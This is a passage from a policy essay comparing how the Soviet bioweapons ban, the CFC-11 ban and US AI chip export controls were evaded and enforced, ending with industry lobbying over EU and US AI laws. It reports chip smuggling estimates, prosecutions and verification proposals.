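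Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted the programme's existence in 1992 under American pressure. He said it had continued until March of that year and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in their posts. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected the same year. According to *Nuclear blindness*, Britain and the United States still believed in 1993 that the work was continuing, and were certain enough to challenge Russia openly about it.

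Russia agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to its military sites, but its negotiators drew out the talks until 1996 without opening the sites. Western governments had more success at the civilian sites, where they paid to convert laboratories to peaceful work and their staff could see what was going on. In 2016 Zilinskas described the military institutes as still closed to outsiders. By then, senior Russian officials were again saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

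### Did the weapons ban make matters worse?

The United States and Britain disarmed while the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme, which fits almost perfectly the premise that rules bind the careful more than the careless. The rest of the displacement argument does not fit the order of events, because the United States had given up its weapons before there was a treaty and the Soviet leadership approved the expansion before signing one.

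The Soviet programme had always been secret, so the convention did not make it secret. When the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced in 1938 that the country was "fully prepared" to use biological and chemical weapons against an aggressor, Kremlin leaders considered the remark a gross indiscretion. The work was also dangerous long before the convention. In 1937 a Soviet weapons researcher unknowingly caught plague at work and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people, and all three died.

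The convention could still have done harm, though it is hard to estimate how much, by reassuring countries that should have been preparing defences. But Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a precedent in the earlier American programme, and that the United States had carelessly published some of that programme's technical details. If the American programme had continued, it could have given Soviet scientists more to copy and Soviet leaders a real competitor. The convention also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds for their demands once they had a witness.

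The convention therefore probably made the world a little safer, though much less so than it would have with effective inspections. Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have signed a treaty that included them.

### Too much CFC-11 in the air

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to end CFC production by 2010. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 in insulating foam and other products, and worldwide emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Emissions could not fall to zero straight away, because old foam in buildings and appliances leaks the gas for decades. To detect cheating, scientists therefore had to work out how much CFC-11 would be in the air if every country complied.

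They can do this because they know roughly how fast the gas disappears. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average before reactions in the upper atmosphere destroy it, so about 1.7 per cent of it should vanish each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration fell by only about 0.85 per cent a year, so new emissions of about 54,000 tonnes a year must have been replacing half of the gas that was destroyed.

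The decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13 per cent, while countries were reporting almost no production.

The team considered innocent explanations. Changes in how air moved through the upper atmosphere could have slowed the destruction of the gas, but simulations suggested that this might account for only up to half of the apparent increase. If old foam were responsible, its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, which the team thought improbable. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

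Two measurements also suggested where the CFC-11 was coming from. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to a source in the north. In Hawaii, air samples with extra CFC-11 had begun to contain extra amounts of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities.

### How wind models locate a source

Hawaii is too far from Asia for precise mapping, so the next study used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. A station records a fairly steady background level of CFC-11, with spikes when polluted air passes over it. Scientists can use weather records to calculate where that air had been over the previous days.

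One spike in CFC-11 shows only that there was a source somewhere along the air's path. Many spikes, arriving on different winds, narrow down the source's location, and clean air from a region is evidence that little is coming from there. Researchers then use a computer to search for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces the measurements. The Sverdlovsk researchers had reasoned in much the same way from the positions of victims and the direction of the wind.

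The 2019 study by Matthew Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than before 2013. The team explained in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide rise. The source of the rest is still unknown because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough. An illegal factory in one of those places would have added to the global total, but scientists could not have traced it.

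### What investigators found in the foam industry

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online business platforms in 2018. Twenty-one replied and 18 of those admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin Global's *China continues to dispute mounting CFC pollution evidence* (2019). Traders said in the EIA's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* that most of the country's foam industry still used the gas because it was better and cheaper. PlasticsToday reported in *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) that the saving was about $150 a tonne compared with the legal substitute.

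Not everyone involved knowingly broke the ban. The New York Times' *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China* traced the gas to factories in the town of Xingfu. One owner had not known that it was illegal or harmful, and some had never heard of the alternatives, according to *The New York Times May Have Solved the Biggest Environmental Mystery*. One expert doubted that Xingfu's factories were new or large enough to explain the whole increase.

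China's government sent inspectors to 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. According to its own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), they tested products from 394 companies and punished six, or 1.5 per cent of those tested. EIA had obtained admissions of CFC-11 use from 18 out of 21 companies.

EIA's sample was small and not random, but the inspectors probably missed a lot of illegal use. The campaign group had published its findings in July, so factories knew to expect scrutiny. Staff at one factory in Hebei told EIA that they received tip-offs before central government inspections and hid their materials. When the ministry sent its own officers to work alongside local ones in 2019, instant tests flagged samples from 37 of 322 companies, about 11 per cent. Laboratories were still checking those results when China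 submitted its report.

The six fines totalled 1.4 million yuan, an average of roughly $34,000 each. A factory that used 100 tonnes a year would have saved about $15,000. By Becker's calculation, a fine of that size deters such a factory only if its chance of being fined in any year is above 44 per cent. Inspectors also destroyed the illegal products they confiscated, which raised the cost of being caught, but a factory could still expect to gain by breaking the ban.

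Producers of CFC-11 faced arrest. Officials demolished two secret factories in July 2018 and a third in May 2019. One was behind a seafood-processing workshop and another in an unused building at a machinery company. The three sites held about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11. China Daily reported that officials had seized another 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018. Together, these amounts are less than 2 per cent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China, so a regulator who relied on seizures would have thought the problem was trivial.

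The ministry could more easily control carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, because only 16 Chinese companies produced it, as a by-product of other chemicals. From June 2019 the ministry stationed supervisors at all 16 in two-week shifts, and it ordered the companies to install meters to record their output. Ten chemical companies also set up a fund that offered informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Gwern Branwen's suggestion of regulating chip factories similarly relies on there being few producers.

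### How far emissions fell

Two papers published in February 2021 covered the aftermath. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) examined worldwide emissions, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) used data from the Korean and Japanese stations. NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the global monitoring networks, combined their results in its *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021).

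| Period | Worldwide emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| Years of high emissions, from 2014 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The fall in worldwide CFC-11 emissions is clearer than the overlapping ranges suggest, because much of the uncertainty concerns how long CFC-11 lasts in the air, and an error there would shift every year's figure in the same direction. Between 2018 and 2019 alone, worldwide emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the worldwide decline from the years of high emissions. Its emissions of carbon tetrachloride and of CFC-12, a gas that factories usually make along with CFC-11, rose and fell similarly, which suggests that factories there had been producing CFC-11 as well as using it.

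Montzka and colleagues think increased enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline in CFC-11 emissions. The pandemic cannot explain the decline, because emissions had fallen before the end of 2019. The timing fits the enforcement explanation less clearly in China, where emissions had already begun to fall in 2018, the year of the first demolitions.

Foam made with illegal CFC-11 may hold between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the gas, which will leak out over many years. Even so, NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, provided that the cuts last.

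The Montreal Protocol was far from backfiring, which, as with carbon dioxide, would have required leakage above 100 per cent. By 2002–2012, CFC-11 emissions were about 300,000 tonnes a year below their peak. According to the 2021 paper, the later excess was 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year, which cancelled roughly 6 to 12 per cent of that reduction. The violation looks larger if the gas trapped in new foam is counted, but even 100,000 tonnes of illegal production a year, the top of the paper's main range, would have cancelled only a third of the reduction. Careless factories did gain an advantage over honest competitors, but the ban still made the world much safer.

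### Why one violation lasted so much longer

| | Soviet biological weapons | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke the treaty | The government, through its own ministries | Private factories, which also broke national law |
| Motive | Military advantage | A saving of about $150 a tonne |
| Evidence outside the site | None, except after an accident | Gas that monitoring stations could detect worldwide |
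| First public sign | 1979, four years after the convention took effect | 2018, about five years after emissions rose |
| What followed | Denials until 1992, and military sites that stayed closed | Inspections and demolitions within months, and normal emissions by 2019 |

Suspicion arose about as quickly in the Soviet case as in the Chinese one. Outsiders could confirm the suspicion about CFC-11 without anyone's permission, because the gas blew across borders and two independent networks were measuring it. This public evidence was also hard for China to dismiss. China was still disputing some of the findings in June 2019, according to Caixin Global, but NRDC's *When in Rome* reports that China acknowledged the problem under diplomatic pressure.

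China's government also had little to lose by enforcing the ban. A legal substitute cost slightly more, and the offenders were small firms it could close. The Soviet government, by contrast, would have had to act against its own army. Better detection might therefore have exposed the weapons programme years earlier without ending it, as the fifteen or so fruitless approaches of 1990 and 1991 suggest.

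Some parts of AI development are easier to detect than others. Outsiders have some chance of noticing the chips, power supply and specialists that frontier training needs. But researchers can pass on a better algorithm in conversation, and a thief can copy a model's trained parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore considers limiting training compute as a stand-in for danger, which the field does not yet understand well enough to regulate directly. Such a limit would miss a developer whose improved algorithm needed less compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declarations are complete as well as correct, and for AI it would be much harder to rule out an undeclared data centre than to inspect a declared one. These checks would also have to be quick, for the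 reasons Fudenberg and Koh gave in 2026. A secret government project to build frontier AI would have a motive like the Soviet Union's, but its chips and electricity use would make it easier to find than a germ laboratory, at least until someone copied the finished model.

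## Export controls on AI chips, smuggling and computing abroad

China tackled illegal CFC-11 partly by supervising the few producers of its main raw material. The United States has tried to limit AI research in China in a similar way, by restricting exports of advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, is American. The controls began in October 2022 and are the largest test so far of restricting an input to AI research.

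Washington did not write its export controls on AI chips as safety rules. Weeks before the first controls, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The controls apply to Chinese companies regardless of how careful they are. They are therefore good evidence on whether developers find ways to get a restricted input, but poor evidence on whether the developers who do so are more reckless.

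### Four years of revisions

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and has both tightened and loosened them. Most of the dates below come from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an account of the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

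| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS covers more chips, and extends the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. |
| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it. |
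| April to July 2025 | BIS restricts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip popular in China, then lifts the restriction. China then limits H20 imports itself. |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The Trump administration decides to allow sales of the stronger H200, and BIS begins to consider some chip exports to China case by case. |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries. |

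In late 2026 the United States still banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. The rules also treat Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries more strictly than buyers in China. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept a presumption that BIS would refuse these subsidiaries a licence. In May BIS confirmed that they still needed one, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

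### Where Chinese developers get their computing power

Smuggling evades the export controls. Someone buys chips openly, usually through a third country, and an intermediary sends them on to China without a licence. Selling the chips inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI, so the Chinese police have no reason to stop the trade.

Renting chips abroad is a form of regulatory arbitrage. Fortune (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and bring the models home. The chips never entered China, and American controls generally allowed such arrangements before November 2026. The new rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements that the law firm Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

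Nvidia responded to the controls by designing weaker chips that complied with them. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, before BIS restricted it in April 2025. These imports had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Such sales comply with the controls, but how much they weaken them depends on where officials set the limit. In 2025 President Trump suggested that he might let China have a chip from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent. The think tank IFP calculated that this chip would have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20.

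Developers can also use Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year (CNAS, 2023). Its later study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The researchers extrapolated from known cases, repeating the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They also found 132 listings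 for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although the researchers warned that sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power as the smuggled chips, because newer chips are far more powerful than older ones. It made two separate estimates and combined them.

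- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Indictments and news reports alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this for doubtful allegations and scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by their likely sales, then added an allowance for chips that never passed through a dealer. The median was 700,000.

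The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A similar calculation for the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and gave 452,000.

These studies are less independent than they look, because they rely on many of the same news reports and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the number of Nvidia chips the Singapore company had imported, at least 136,000, and the number Nvidia found at its sites, about 86,000. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. It also had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. Its central figure was 25 per cent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considered anything from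 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, looked at records that name individual chips and found only 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought. It said these findings almost certainly understated the trade.

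The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest recent figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 draws a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly a million of them.

### Prosecutions and Jensen Huang's testimony

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department has accused several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Prosecutors state in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers arrived there in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest they think most of the servers did. Smaller American cases involved Hao Global (1,776 chips reached China, judging by its plea deal), ALX Solutions (about 1,600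 chips) and Janford Realtor (400). Singapore has separately charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

Prosecution has been slow. BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomacy explains the delay, rather than industry capture or a shortage of inspectors.

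Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers that contain Nvidia chips, as PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged such smuggling to China. Senators also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials reportedly suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, but Huang does not believe the executive has such links.

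Huang said the problem arose further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public when he said there was no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie," Huang replied, saying he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He also said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections in which Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes.

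After the hearing, Nvidia said that Huang had "made clear NVIDIA's compliance with export control laws" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Both statements can be true even if chips are smuggled on a large scale, because a manufacturer can obey the law while someone who buys from its customers breaks it. The committee's investigation is continuing.

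### A rough leakage rate

For chips, the leakage rate is the computing power that Chinese developers obtained despite the controls, divided by the power that the controls denied them. The amount denied is unknowable because it depends on what they would have bought without the controls, but a rough calculation narrows the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's figures imply that China got about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production.

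If Chinese companies would have had 20 per cent of the world total without controls, or 4 million, then the controls denied them 2.8 million. If smugglers brought in 660,000, the leakage rate is 24 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for two other shares and for both ends of Epoch AI's range. Its last column adds computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimated that they can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, including rented chips. Subtracting Epoch AI's figures for chips inside China leaves roughly 900,000 rented abroad.

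| China's share without controls | Denied by the controls | Leakage, low smuggling estimate | Leakage, median | Leakage, high | Median plus renting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.8 million | 16% | 37% | 89% | 87% |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 10% | 24% | 57% | 56% |
| 30% | 4.8 million | 6% | 14% | 33% | 33% |

A plausible range for smuggling alone is therefore about 10 to 60 per cent, and renting could roughly double the median estimate. The estimate for renting is particularly weak. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and Chinese companies serving foreign customers would have rented some chips abroad anyway. In the first row, adding renting to the high smuggling estimate would give a rate of 139 per cent, which would mean that Chinese companies obtained more computing power than they would have bought freely. At least one of those figures must be wrong.

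The shares in the first column are also guesses. Chinese companies might have bought less than their size suggests, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the controls led Chinese manufacturers to make chips they would not otherwise have made, the leakage figure should include those chips and would be higher.

The controls probably did little to reduce the world's supply of AI computing, because Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tighter controls, argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. The controls mainly changed who does frontier research. A rule that moves chips from Chinese laboratories to American ones does little for anyone who wants to slow frontier AI everywhere because they fear a catastrophe, unless the American laboratories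 are more careful. The smuggling studies did not measure whether they are.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The argument that export controls gained time rests mainly on how far Chinese chips lag behind American ones. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in 2024. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

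These shortages have affected Chinese developers. DeepSeek had to delay training its next model because it was using Huawei chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. CNAS looked at 22 notable models built entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware was public, and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. Smuggling helps, but Epoch AI judged in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that it was unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to significantly close the gap with the largest American cloud companies. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

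The controls have also raised costs for some buyers. One smuggler reportedly arranged 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, and Epoch AI puts typical black-market prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But a *Financial Times* report from September 2024, which CNAS cites, found that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

The opposing argument is that the controls gave China a reason to stop depending on American technology. Chinese companies learned to get more out of each chip, such as by processing many users' requests together, and they will keep these methods even if the controls are lifted. IFP reports that Chinese regulators also banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic ones. A government that feared losing access to foreign chips would want its companies to switch early.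 Huang told the Senate committee that older American chips should be free to compete abroad where the government allows it. Some supporters of such sales hope they would take customers from Huawei.

China might have pursued its own chips anyway, and nobody can observe how quickly it would have done so without the controls. The evidence that the controls have delayed China is stronger than the evidence that China has successfully replaced American chips. Chinese companies have good reasons to buy Huawei chips, but Huawei cannot make enough of them, partly because other American controls limit its access to memory and manufacturing equipment. Selling China weaker Nvidia chips would give it computing power immediately, while any loss to Huawei would take years to matter. The American hardware advantage is temporary, however, and its value depends on what the United States does with the time.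 Anyone who claims that slowing American AI would hand the lead to China has to account for this hardware gap.

### Checking who rents the chips

The November 2026 rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. The limit applies both to single sites and to the combined total of linked data centres. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, but made an exception for American companies operating there.

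Such checks work only if a provider can find out who its customer is. Huang told senators that Nvidia struggles to know the end users of its chips because "they're not my customers". A cloud company has the same problem when a customer acts for someone else. C4ADS found it hard to establish who owned even Megaspeed, which was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. The checks also hurt legitimate business. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud projects that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

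Another objection is that the rule may make training harder to monitor. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and use foreign data centres only to run them. The operator of a Malaysian data centre that depends on American chips has to answer its suppliers' questions and can cut off a customer. Neither check is possible with smuggled chips in China. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in a piece published by CNAS that America should rent chips to China instead of selling them. This would keep the hardware where America could still oversee it, but it would also give Chinese developers the computing power the controls are meant to deny them.

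### Checking where the chips are

CNAS recommends software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. If a chip stops replying, officials learn which buyer to investigate, though not where the chip has gone. BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of an export licence.

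Nvidia has developed its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of chips. Huang acknowledged that not every customer or country would accept it. If the tool remains optional, smugglers will not use it, even if honest customers do. A proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* predicts that the industry will resist because of the cost and complexity, and that smuggling networks will adapt. Location checks also would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in permitted places.

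CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* suggests certifying chip distributors, requiring approved shipping companies and tracking deliveries with digital documents. These measures would make it harder to divert a shipment on its way to the buyer, but they would be less useful against a buyer that receives the chips openly and resells them later.

### More investigators

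In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million. CNAS supported the increase. It estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. CNAS expected fines to pay for the extra staff, since several cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million.

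Those figures suggest that the penalties are already high enough to deter smuggling if smugglers were likely to pay them. The average profit in the three cases was about $47 million, so by Becker's calculation a $200 million penalty would deter a similar scheme if the chance of paying it were above 23 per cent. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but far fewer smugglers pay a fine. Many operate through shell companies abroad that have few assets for a court to seize. CNAS also proposes giving informants a share of the penalties, as American securities regulators do. This could uncover schemes that inspectors miss.

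New investigators would still need permission from other governments to search premises abroad, as investigators had from Singapore when they visited Megaspeed in June 2025. They would also depend on their superiors to act on what they found. If Trump's account of the Megaspeed delay is right, a larger budget would not have shortened it.

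## Lobbying and threats to leave over European and American AI law

Chinese developers got round the American chip controls by buying or renting chips in third countries. Developers in Europe and the United States have faced laws on AI models themselves, and have mostly responded by lobbying and warning that they might leave. Critics of these laws claim that strict rules drive developers out and that the industry writes the rules. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company that can write its own rules has little reason to move.

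### The fight over general-purpose models in Brussels

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because the same model can write a poem or sort job applications. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers had to decide whether to regulate the developers of such models or only the companies that put them to high-risk uses.

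OpenAI had already lobbied for the second option. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which *Time* published in June 2023, it argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's draft could lead innovative companies to move abroad.

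The strongest opposition came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. One of Mistral's advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Mistral argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models.

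The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Under the compromise of December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and adopt a copyright policy, though the duties are lighter for most open-weight models. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also test for and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as an independent European champion.

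### Signing the code and withholding products

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published the month before, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, although Mistral had just joined more than 40 European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

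The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, so refusing to sign is neither arbitrage nor evasion. Meta gave up an easy way to show compliance and must persuade regulators by other means. The code therefore did less to separate careful developers from careless ones than a purely voluntary pledge would have.

Several companies also held products back from Europe, but the best-known cases had little to do with the AI Act:

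| Product | What the company did | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Left the European Union out of its wide release in May 2023, then launched there in July | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | Announced in June 2024 that Europeans would have to wait; brought it to their iPhones in April 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Withheld them from European users from 2024 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, chiefly data protection |

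All three decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. They concerned where a company offered a product and did not require it to move research. Researchers at Meta's Paris laboratory did much of the work on the first Llama model, and two of them left to help found Mistral, also in Paris.

The companies had more success in delaying other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. One reason it gave was that the technical standards were not finished. The proposal left the duties on frontier developers in force, so it would mainly help companies that use AI in sensitive decisions.

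### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that it covered any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

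Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made many of them, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whatever their use, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous.

Legal commentators complained that SB 1047 and New York's similar RAISE Act had vague terms, poorly funded enforcement, and fines too small for large companies but too heavy for small ones. Salib (2025), a law professor who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, replied in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that such objections apply to almost any law. Both bills covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, left the choice of safeguards to the developer and barred private lawsuits.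 Salib expected worse law, or none, if such bills failed.

### The laws that passed

No American state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk when Salib wrote in June 2025, but two did by the end of the year. Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, in September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

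| | RAISE as the legislature passed it | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those spending at least $100 million on training | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish a safety plan, and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents |
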